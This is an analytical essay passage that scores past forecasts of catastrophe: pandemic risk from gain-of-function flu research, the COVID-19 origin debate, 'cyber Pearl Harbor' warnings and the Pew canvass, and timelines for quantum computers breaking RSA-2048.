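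If hundreds of thousands of people have the necessary skills, the SecureBio scientists need to explain why nobody has used them to cause a catastrophe. Pinker's explanation is that hardly anyone wants to. If he is right, inexperience has protected us less than we thought, and a single determined person could be more dangerous than we would expect from the absence of catastrophes so far. The other explanation is that the task is harder than the SecureBio scientists believe. We can't tell from the record so far which explanation is right.

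A better test is to give novices harmless laboratory tasks and count how many succeed, as researchers have done in trials of AI assistance. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* treats the share of expertise that is truly tacit as an open empirical question, a more cautious position than the word "myth" implies.

### Screening and laboratories for hire

If skill is a weaker barrier than it seemed, preventing misuse depends more on the companies that sell DNA. Garfinkel and colleagues counted at least 45 firms worldwide in 2007 that could supply DNA as long as a gene or a genome. Their policy options included requiring these firms to screen orders for dangerous sequences and having someone verify that customers were legitimate.

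Many large suppliers now do both, but governments have been slow to require it. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House went further with a plan for federally funded researchers to buy only from firms that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that plan within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. That October Gillum (2025) described the rules as fragmented and called for oversight that institutions can carry out.

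Commercial laboratories now also let people buy practical skill that they would once have had to learn. A customer can pay a contract laboratory to do experiments, or send instructions over the internet to a "cloud lab", where machines do much of the work. This is a legal version of Kuhn's hired scientists, but the company can check who the customer is, ask what the work is for and refuse to do it. Hobbyists working alone avoid these checks but still need the skill themselves.

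## Estimates that gain-of-function research would cause a pandemic

The warnings about amateurs concerned an ability that people did not yet have, but trained scientists could already do gain-of-function research. In the dispute over that research, the forecast was about how often one of their accidents would start a pandemic.

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or microbe new properties, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study how it might evolve in nature. The dispute began in 2011 over H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier called his "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you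 can make". A US advisory board asked both teams to hold back their papers while it examined the security risks. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

### The calculation

Everyone in the dispute used roughly the same method. They estimated the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus in one laboratory-year (one laboratory working for one year), then multiplied it by the chance that the infection spreads around the world. If p is the first number, s the second and L the number of laboratory-years, then:

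Chance of a pandemic = 1 − (1 − p × s)ᴸ

When the risk is small, this is close to p × s × L.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took p from American accident reports, which recorded four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at high-security laboratories, or 0.2% a year. For s they used 5% to 60%, a range from simple models of how flu spreads. Multiplying the two gave a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. They also used records from one US government institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. That rate gave a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

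They then estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. They assumed that the new virus would infect 24–38% of the world's population, as past flu pandemics had, and kill 1–60% of the people it infected. The lowest of these inputs give about 17 million deaths, so the 2 million looks like a mistake. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

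Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They said it could be too high, because the laboratories doing this work had extra protections and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But it could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which made the infection rate look lower than it was, and because other countries might have weaker standards.

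### "33 billion years"

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started with the same accident reports and calculated that his own laboratory would cause an infection that spread to other people less than once every 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a comment that this is more than twice the age of the universe.

He reached this figure by reducing the American numbers step by step:

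| Reason for the reduction | Divides the risk by about |
|---|---|
| None of the reported infections was a virus, and only ten people had access to his laboratory | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Treated, vaccinated staff give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 |

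The first four steps make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make onward spread about 20,000 times less likely. Together they lower the risk by a factor of about 40 million.

Fouchier admitted that nobody had measured how much his laboratory's protections helped, and said he was assuming "at least a factor of 10". Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called that number arbitrary and made the same complaint about the factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought the clinical evidence supported a factor of 5 to 8, rather than 100, for the reduced infectiousness of treated staff. They also objected that Fouchier had counted some protections twice, because many workers in the original accident data already had vaccines and drugs.

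The absence of virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate were 0.15% per laboratory-year (three divided by 2,044), there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no infections. That puts the upper limit on the rate at about 0.15%, barely below the original 0.2%. Only some of those laboratories worked with viruses, so the limit should be higher.

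A more serious problem is that the protections can fail together. Drugs and quarantine only work if someone notices the exposure. Together they reduce the risk 500-fold by Fouchier's figures, but if one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, they can't reduce it more than tenfold. Lipsitch and Inglesby described three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe, so the people who received it had no reason to take precautions.

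Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures have weaknesses too. They took accident rates for other microbes in ordinary high-security laboratories and applied them to flu research with much stricter precautions. And none of the 11 laboratory infections reported to the CDC from 2004 to 2010 spread to anyone else, as Merler and colleagues (2013) noted in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Fouchier was probably right that his laboratory was safer than average, but his evidence could not show that it was millions of times safer.

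Both sides also had positions to defend. Fouchier did this research for a living, and Lipsitch was a leading critic of it.

### The government's assessment

The US government paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, $1.1 million for an independent analysis of the research's risks and benefits. The first version ran to 1,001 pages, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

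Gryphon mostly gave relative risks. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) estimated that work on the SARS virus was about 3% as likely to infect someone as work on seasonal flu, largely because SARS laboratories take more precautions. The government had also wanted absolute risks, but *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) explained that the data needed to estimate them did not exist. For example, the United States did not know how many high-security laboratories it had.

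The biggest gap in the data was on human error, which Gryphon judged the main source of risk. It estimated that someone was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the fan was to fail. But the firm found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, so it borrowed figures mainly from aerospace and nuclear power. Later accident reports support its emphasis on human error. Of 128 incidents reported to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 86 were due to human error, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019).

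Gryphon's draft gave one rough absolute estimate, which Klotz (2015) quotes in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. Its models gave a laboratory flu infection about a 2% chance of causing a local outbreak, and a local outbreak about a 20% chance of becoming a pandemic, so s, the chance that an infection causes a pandemic, was 0.4%. The firm knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years. It calculated that if three had gone unnoticed, those laboratories together would cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

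### One example, very different answers

In 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread between mammals through the air, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026). If they all continued for ten years, that would total 140 laboratory-years.

With Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest numbers, the risk per laboratory-year is 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, and the chance of a pandemic over the ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.0012)¹⁴⁰, or about 15%. With Fouchier's highest numbers, the risk per laboratory-year is 0.000001 × 0.00003, and the chance over the same period is about one in 240 million.

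| Whose numbers | Infection per laboratory-year | Chance that it spreads | Pandemic in 140 laboratory-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5–60% | 1.4–15% |
| Gryphon, seasonal flu precautions | 0.15% | 0.4% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Gryphon, SARS precautions | 0.0045% | 0.4% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Fouchier | 0.0001% | 0.00025–0.003% | 1 in 240 million or less |

The Gryphon rows depend on the guess about three unnoticed infections. The Fouchier row depends on the assumption that all 14 laboratories are as careful as Fouchier said his was.

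Most of the disagreement is over the chance that an infection spreads. Gryphon's infection rate for ordinary flu work is close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but its estimate of the chance of spread is between 12 and 150 times lower. Lipsitch and Fouchier differ enormously on both inputs, but the gap is ten times wider for spread than for infection.

Klotz, a critic of the research, thought Gryphon's 0.4% was about 50 times too low, because one infected worker could start a pandemic without first causing a separate local outbreak. He still used Gryphon's number to show how much the size of the disaster matters. He assumed SARS-level precautions and a virus that would kill 90 million people, and got about 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year. He argued that no ethics board would approve a study it expected to kill 16 people a year. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats a one-in-40,000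 risk as negligible, although a full comparison would also count any lives the research might save.

Fouchier argued that gain-of-function research would save lives by helping to predict and prevent natural pandemics, which had occurred about every 30 years. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted this. They also pointed out that such a benefit was hard to reconcile with low risk, because if his viruses would spread poorly between people, studying them would reveal less about which natural viruses might cause a pandemic.

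### What would count as a hit

A pandemic would clearly match these predictions if it started when someone in a laboratory caught a virus that researchers had made more dangerous. Escapes of natural viruses are evidence about laboratory accidents, but they don't meet this definition. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* lists three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in 2003 and 2004 and a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in the 1970s. Some scientists also blame a laboratory or a vaccine trial for the 1977 flu epidemic, but that virus was an old human strain.

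No pandemic is known to have come from the bird flu experiments, but this is only weak evidence about who was right. Even on Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate, the chance of no pandemic in 140 laboratory-years is about 85%. The evidence would favour Fouchier's view by ten to one only after roughly 1,900 laboratory-years without a pandemic, which would take 14 laboratories about 137 years.

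Infections would be a much quicker test because they should be more common than pandemics. In 1,000 laboratory-years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate implies about two infections, while Fouchier's implies a one-in-a-thousand chance of any. But researchers can count infections only if laboratories look for them and report them. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed a national database of accidents and near misses, modelled on the one that US aviation set up after a 1974 crash that killed 92 people. Weeks before that crash, the same mistake had nearly caused another airline's crew to crash, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. Ritterson and Casagrande thought $5 million a year would pay for significant progress on both accident tracking and safety research.

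### The origin of COVID-19

COVID-19 could be the pandemic that the critics warned about, but nobody has established where the virus came from. Many of the earliest known cases were linked to a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and investigators later found genetic traces of susceptible animals in stalls that tested positive for the virus. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The case for a laboratory accident is largely that Wuhan has a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses and that China has refused to share important records. No public evidence shows that the laboratory had the virus before the outbreak.

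US intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin of COVID-19 since 2021. The table shows their positions in 2023, except for the CIA's, which is from January 2025 because the agency was undecided until then.

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Infected animal | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
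| CIA | Laboratory | Low |

Another agency remained undecided. German newspapers reported in 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had privately put the chance of a laboratory accident at 80–95% in 2020. Counting agencies is a poor way to settle the question because they relied on much of the same evidence and most had low confidence in their judgements.

Scientists lean against a research accident as the origin of COVID-19. In 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts. On average they put the chance of a research accident at about 21%, and roughly a fifth thought it was the more likely origin. Virologists have an obvious interest in the answer, but experts from other fields gave similar estimates.

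Even proof of a laboratory accident would not show that the forecast was right. A researcher could have caught a natural virus while collecting or studying samples, and almost all the US agencies judged that the pandemic virus had not been genetically engineered. If the survey's 21% estimate for a laboratory accident is right and, say, half of such accidents would involve an enhanced virus, the chance that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic is about 10%. The forecast therefore remains unscored, for the same reason that the bet between Rees and Pinker did not settle the scientific question.

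Proof that a pandemic began with gain-of-function research would be strong evidence that this kind of research can be disastrous. But it would not confirm the 0.01–0.1% estimate, which was about flu research and relied on American accident rates. It also would not strictly refute Fouchier, who was describing one laboratory in Rotterdam.

### Policy without a number

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and written a policy. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted 18 NIH projects that it might affect.

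The White House issued guidance in January 2017 on reviewing gain-of-function projects before funding them. That December the health department adopted a review framework, and the NIH lifted the funding pause. Gryphon's assessment had informed the debate, but officials had no agreed estimate of the risk and set no numerical limit on it. Ritterson and Casagrande complained that the January guidance did not address the missing accident data.

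A broader policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it and to halt funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

The replacement policy, issued in July 2026, ends federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including work that could make a pathogen more contagious or help it evade the immune system. It covers all pathogens, not just the three groups of viruses covered by the 2014 pause. A new government board will review proposals that might fall under the ban, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight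 of foreign collaboration* that officials planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November. The ban doesn't cover private research, though the government says it will consider new laws or regulations.

Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules for more than a decade, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. The tuberculosis suspensions support her view somewhat, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. In *High Risk Research* (2026), the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, had already asked the health department to tell the public more about how it judges these risks.

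## The "cyber Pearl Harbor" expected since 1991

An older warning of the same kind came in June 1991, when Winn Schwartau, an American security analyst, told a congressional committee that badly protected computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". He was referring to Japan's surprise attack on the US naval base in Hawaii in 1941. Officials repeated the warning for decades, later calling the event a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Most of them gave no date, so nobody can score their warnings, but a few forecasts about cyberattacks did have deadlines.

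### From Schwartau to Panetta

At least three other people have some claim to the phrase, according to *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Straub, 2021). The scenarios behind it were dramatic from the start, and *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) collects many of them. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who said he could "shut down America" with $1 million and 20 people. In a 2010 book, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake imagined a cyberattack that wrecked or disrupted all US infrastructure in 15 minutes and killed thousands.

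The Defense Science Board (1996), which advises the Pentagon, predicted that by 2005 the ability to attack US information systems would be "widespread" among terrorists, organised criminals and foreign spy agencies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Coming Cyberwar*. The prediction was right about criminals and spies, who were routinely breaking into American computers by 2005, but wrong about terrorists. Eight years later, the US director of national intelligence still thought a lack of resources would probably hold terrorists back, according to Garamone (2013), in *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List*.

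Other warnings had no deadline. In 1998 the hacker group L0pht told the U.S. Senate that a small, skilled team with enough resources could shut down utilities and communications. The next year John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said that the cyber Pearl Harbor would hit "commercial infrastructure" rather than Navy ships, according to a later article on HITB, a security news site.

Leon Panetta made the phrase famous. As CIA director, he told senators that the next Pearl Harbor "could very well be a cyberattack" (quoted in Trautman, 2016, *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?*). In October 2012, as defence secretary, he said that a hostile country or extremist group could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or black out large parts of the country (Panetta, 2012, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*). Several such attacks at once, combined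 with a physical attack, could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor", he said.

Panetta called this a "pre-9/11 moment" but gave no date or probability. As evidence, he cited intrusions into some of the systems that control American infrastructure and a virus called Shamoon, which two months earlier had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Both were alarming, but neither came close to the damage of a derailed train. Shamoon erased office computers, but oil production continued.

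### The critics

George Smith, who wrote about computer viruses, made the sceptical case early in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), showing that some of the official evidence was weak. Hundreds of articles and reports had repeated the claim that hackers broke into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The Pentagon had received about 500 reports of intrusions and multiplied that number by 500 because it guessed that only one intrusion in 500 was reported.

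Smith also found that two academics had treated an April Fool's joke as a real case. In the joke, hackers broke into the computer that controls the Hubble telescope and rerouted White House phone calls to "Marcel Marceau University", a school of mime. The Defense Science Board seems to have believed the joke too. Its 1996 report, *Information Warfare*, lists a gang that broke into the Hubble computers and rerouted White House calls, but doesn't mention the mime school.

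Smith's most serious complaint was about secrecy. After a 1997 exercise, Hamre said that a Pentagon team had proved it knew how to take down the country's power system, but the Pentagon would not release the proof. Smith thought outsiders should be very sceptical until the Pentagon released it. He also noted that many of the people giving these warnings sold security products or worked for the government.

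Smith's forecasts have a mixed record. He doubted that viruses would make useful weapons, because attackers would need inside knowledge of the target and could not control the spread. Stuxnet, a computer worm that Straub attributes to US and Israeli intelligence, showed that they could be useful. It helped destroy up to a fifth of the centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, according to Elon University's *Networking everything magnifies vulnerabilities and dangers*. Smith was right that the spread would be hard to control. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that permanently scrambled data, in Ukraine, and it spread around the world and back into Russia. He had also suggested that nobody would notice a few extra viruses in a war, but NotPetya was widely noticed.

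Lawson, a communication scholar, assumed that hackers could disable infrastructure on a large scale and asked whether society would then collapse, as many of the scenarios implied. Historical evidence suggests it would not. Electricity generation rose in Britain, Germany and Italy during the Second World War, despite the bombing. In 2003 an accidental two-day blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost $4–10 billion, but there was no panic, and New Yorkers directed traffic themselves.

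In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) traced the phrase through 25 years of American debate and found that it mostly kept the same meaning, a cyberattack with catastrophic physical effects. They found that government officials did the most to spread it, though they had little evidence and were often vague about who would attack, and that journalists repeated it uncritically. In C4ISRNET's *Is ‘Pearl Harbor’ still a valid cyber metaphor?*, they also argued that such talk could make it harder to recognise other threats, such as Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. This is plausible but hard to prove, because we can't know whether a calmer debate would have prepared the country better.

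### The Pew canvass

The best test of the warning is a question asked in the winter of 2013–14. The Pew Research Center (2014), a US research organisation, and Elon University asked technology experts and other interested people whether, by 2025, a major cyber attack would have done "widespread harm" to a nation's security and to its ability to protect itself and its people. They defined widespread harm as "significant loss of life" or losses, damage or theft "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars".

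In Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014), 61% of the 1,642 respondents said yes and 39% said no. Pew called this a canvassing rather than a survey because the respondents selected themselves. It invited more than 12,000 people, including subscribers to its mailing list, and a third of those who took part gave their main interest in the internet as "other".

The 61% is also a share of respondents rather than a probability. If every respondent had put the chance of an attack at 55%, all of them would have said yes. Treated as a forecast anyway, it has a Brier score of 0.15 if the attack happened and 0.37 if it didn't.

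The written comments show that respondents interpreted the question differently. Christian Huitema, a Microsoft engineer, thought the theft of trade secrets was already costing tens of billions of dollars. Jason Pontin, the editor of *MIT Technology Review*, called Stuxnet a "Pearl Harbor" event but said it fell below Pew's threshold. Dave Kissoondoyal, a company director, answered yes but wrote that he "would not say" a major attack would have caused widespread harm.

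### Did it happen?

Pew's wording requires "a major cyber attack", so a single attack has to do the damage. The deadline is ambiguous, since "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year, but no attack during 2025 was large enough for this to matter. These are the main candidates:

| Attack | Harm to a nation's security or defence | Deaths or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Set back Iran's nuclear programme | No known deaths, far below $10 billion |
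| Ukrainian blackouts, 2015 and 2016 | Slight | No known deaths, small cost |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Some, mainly in Ukraine | About $10 billion worldwide |
| Ransomware in Costa Rica, 2022 | Serious disruption of government | Far below $10 billion |
| Ransomware at Change Healthcare, 2024 | Little | About $3 billion |

Stuxnet came before the question was asked, so at best it shows that such attacks were possible. The Ukrainian blackouts, the first that hackers are known to have caused, demonstrated what Panetta feared, but on a much smaller scale. In December 2015 about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, and a year later part of Kyiv lost it for about an hour.

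NotPetya is the only attack whose cost comes close to "tens of billions" of dollars. The usual $10 billion figure comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. The White House did not publish its method. Six of the worst-hit companies, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping line Maersk, reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion is an estimate. Federal Reserve economists later calculated that the victims' customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits, which makes $10 billion believable. But the true cost would have to be about twice that to qualify.

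Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has done a different kind of damage. Ransomware attacks may well have cost tens of billions of dollars in total, but no single attack has cost that much. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a gang crippled several ministries. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, cost its owner about $3 billion. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an industry body, estimated that a 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion. Health economists in Minnesota estimated that attacks on US hospitals killed 42 to 67 elderly patients from 2016 to 2021.

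Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on how one reads the definition in brackets in Pew's question. If it replaces the main phrase, any attack that costs tens of billions of dollars counts, wherever the losses fall. NotPetya then falls just short, unless its $10 billion in losses is rounded up. If an attack must also weaken a nation's ability to defend itself, the forecast clearly did not come true, because NotPetya's losses fell largely on companies in many countries and Ukraine went on defending itself. Someone who ignored the brackets altogether could say it came true because of Stuxnet, or because hackers, probably Chinese, stole 21.5 million background-check files from the US government.

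The most natural reading requires both, because the brackets define only "widespread harm" and the rest of the phrase still applies. On that reading, the majority raised a false alarm, and the score of 0.37 is worse than the 0.25 that an answer of 50% would have received.

In fairness to them, Pew's financial threshold was very high. The 2003 blackout cost at most $10 billion, so hackers could have cut power to 50 million people for two days without reaching it, even though almost anyone would have called that a cyber Pearl Harbor.

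The most accurate respondents predicted less dramatic harm. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist, expected billions in damage to factories or utilities, but thought it would build up so slowly that people would accept it as another cost. Herb Lin of the US National Academies thought sabotage of individual companies was more likely than a national disaster.

### "A remote chance"

In March 2013, five months after Panetta's speech, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, gave the Senate a much calmer forecast. Garamone reported that US intelligence agencies saw "a remote chance" of a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure in the next two years that would cause long-term, wide-scale disruption, such as a regional power cut.

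No such attack had happened by March 2015, so the forecast was right. The official American scale issued that year uses "remote" for a chance of 1–5%, which gives a Brier score of at most 0.0025. But the forecast was easy, because nothing like this had ever happened in the United States and anyone who relied on the base rate would have done as well. Two years without an attack had a 95% chance under Clapper's estimate of 5% and an 80% chance under a pessimist's estimate of 20%, so the outcome only slightly favours Clapper's.

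Clapper's forecast about lesser attacks was more impressive. He said less skilled attackers could get into some poorly protected networks that control functions such as power generation, but that the effects would probably be limited. Later that year, an Iranian hacker got into the control system of a small dam near New York City. US prosecutors said he could not have opened the gate, because workers had disconnected it for maintenance.

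In a January 2014 assessment excerpted by the Atlantic Council (2014), the agencies also anticipated that attacks that delete data or disable systems would become more likely. That year Iranian hackers wiped computers at a Las Vegas casino company, and North Korean hackers did the same at Sony Pictures. According to Straub, the head of the National Security Agency called the Sony attack a cyber Pearl Harbor, although it hit a film studio and killed nobody.

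Panetta described what attackers could do, and Clapper described how likely they were to do it soon, so the two did not strictly contradict each other. But people who heard only Panetta's speech would not have known that the intelligence agencies thought the chance was so small.

### Restraint or inability?

Defenders say the warnings described a real weakness, and that the attack hasn't come because the countries capable of it have held back. Clapper's agencies partly agreed. As quoted in GBH's *Is All the Talk About Cyberwarfare Just Hype* (2013), they thought Russia and China were unlikely to launch a devastating attack outside a military conflict or crisis, and that the necessary skill was out of reach for most other attackers. AI that hacks on its own could give more attackers that ability.

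Later evidence supports the claim about weakness. In February 2024, US agencies announced that Chinese hackers had been hiding in the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a conflict. The United States may have done something similar in January 2026, when much of Caracas lost power as US forces seized Venezuela's president. President Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise that we have".

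The war in Ukraine is the best test of the restraint argument, because Russia has had little reason to hold back there. On the day of the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used. In December 2023 they wiped thousands of computers at Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers, many of them for days. Both attacks were serious, but missiles and drones have done far more damage to the power grid than hackers have.

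Restraint doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because hackers would probably have done much more damage in Ukraine if it were. Years of practice and a lot of foreign help partly protected the Ukrainians, and a surprised victim would have neither. But it also seems hard to cause lasting physical damage with a computer. In December 2025 hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people, but the power and heat stayed on.

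As of early December 2026, no cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a long regional blackout in the United States or mass deaths anywhere. If the people who gave the warnings meant an even chance of such an attack every five years, the probability of 35 years without one would be under 1%. With a yearly chance of 2%, it would be 49%.

Those years are good evidence against the idea that terrorists or criminals were about to black out America. But they included no war between the United States and either Russia or China, so they are very weak evidence about what China would do to the American grid in a war over Taiwan.

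## Dates for a quantum computer that breaks encryption

Forecasts of a quantum computer that breaks encryption are easier to score than warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor, which most officials gave without a date. Researchers have estimated when, and with what probability, a quantum computer will complete one well-defined task, breaking RSA-2048.

RSA-2048 is a common form of public-key encryption. A bank publishes a key that anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps a private key that unscrambles it. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who could find the primes could work out the private key. Ordinary computers can't find them when the product is 2,048 bits long (617 digits). In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find them by working out how often a series of remainders repeats. For example, dividing successive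 powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2² − 1 and 2² + 1 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Shor's method also breaks another common kind of encryption, called elliptic-curve encryption. Longer keys will not protect either kind, as the quantum computing researcher Michele Mosca explained in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (2015), so any replacement has to use different mathematics.

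The danger starts before the machine exists, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and store them until a quantum computer can decrypt them. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". If a spy intercepts a diplomat's message in 2026 and a quantum computer arrives in 2040, switching to better encryption in 2035 will not protect that message.

### The forecasts

In 2015 Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. In a later talk, Mosca (2017) cited *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) for these odds and listed a forecast he had made in 1996, "20 qubits in 20 years". Qubits are the quantum version of a computer's bits. IBM announced a 20-qubit machine in late 2017, about a year later than he had forecast.

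The security writer Bruce Schneier had predicted a much longer wait of 30 to 40 years. He withdrew this forecast in *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World* (2015) because the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, seemed to expect a machine much sooner. The NSA's plan to change its encryption was weak evidence about the date, because an agency whose secrets must last for decades would have to change early even if it expected the machine to take 30 to 40 years.

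Since 2019 Mosca and his colleague Marco Piani have run a yearly survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. Experts choose one of seven probability ranges for the chance that someone will build a machine that can break RSA-2048 in under 24 hours. The table combines the survey's results from the 2022, 2024 and 2025 editions of the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report*.

| Survey | Experts | Median, within 10 years | Median, within 15 years | Average, within 10 years |
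|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | About 5% | 30–70% | 10–27% |
| 2024 | 32 | 5–30% | 30–70% | 19–34% |
| 2025 | 26 | About 30% | Above 70% | 28–49% |

Each average is a range because Mosca and Piani calculated it twice, once from the bottom of every expert's chosen range and once from the top.

The ten-year figures rose partly because the ten-year period ended in 2032 for experts answering in 2022 and in 2035 for those answering in 2025. Their estimates for any given calendar year changed much less. In 2022 the median expert gave roughly even odds by 2037, and in 2025 the answers reached even odds somewhere between 2035 and 2040. Both are several years later than Mosca's 2031.

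The jump in 2025 may also be partly due to how the survey works. An expert who moved from 25% to 35% would raise the upper average by 1.5 percentage points, because Mosca and Piani would count the answer as 70% instead of 30%. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, points out that the panel has shrunk and that none of its members is based in China. Mosca and Piani disclose that they work for a company that sells protection against quantum attacks, and Ivezic runs a consulting firm in the same business.

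Experts disagree widely. One respondent in 2024 put the chance of such a computer within ten years at "near-zero" but thought progress could accelerate very suddenly. Another found the question hard because so few engineering projects have overcome similarly difficult problems that there is almost no data for calculating a base rate.

### How large a machine?

Qubits make errors so often that designers combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of how many physical qubits it takes to break RSA-2048 have fallen. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, put the number at 20 million. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, cut that estimate about 20-fold without assuming better hardware.

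Gidney, who works at Google, saved qubits mainly by using approximate arithmetic and storing idle qubits more densely. The approximations reduced the number of logical qubits from over 6,000 to about 1,400. Of these, 1,280 spend most of their time in storage, where each takes up 430 physical qubits instead of the usual 1,352. Storage therefore needs about 550,000 physical qubits, the active logical qubits need 177,000, and the computing area needs 170,000, for a total of about 900,000. The drawback is that breaking a single key would take about five days, because each attempt takes 12 hours and the machine needs about nine attempts on average.

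That is too slow for the survey question, which sets a limit of 24 hours. If a government built Gidney's machine and used it to read its rivals' secrets, a strict scorer would still have to say that the event had not happened.

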